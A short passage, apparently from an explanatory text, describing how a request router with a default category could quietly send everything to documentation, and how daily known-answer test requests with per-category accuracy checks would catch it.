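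A router with a default category could fail in the same way, sending every request to the documentation while appearing to work. The firm can catch this by sending the live system a few dozen requests with known answers each day and checking accuracy separately for each category.
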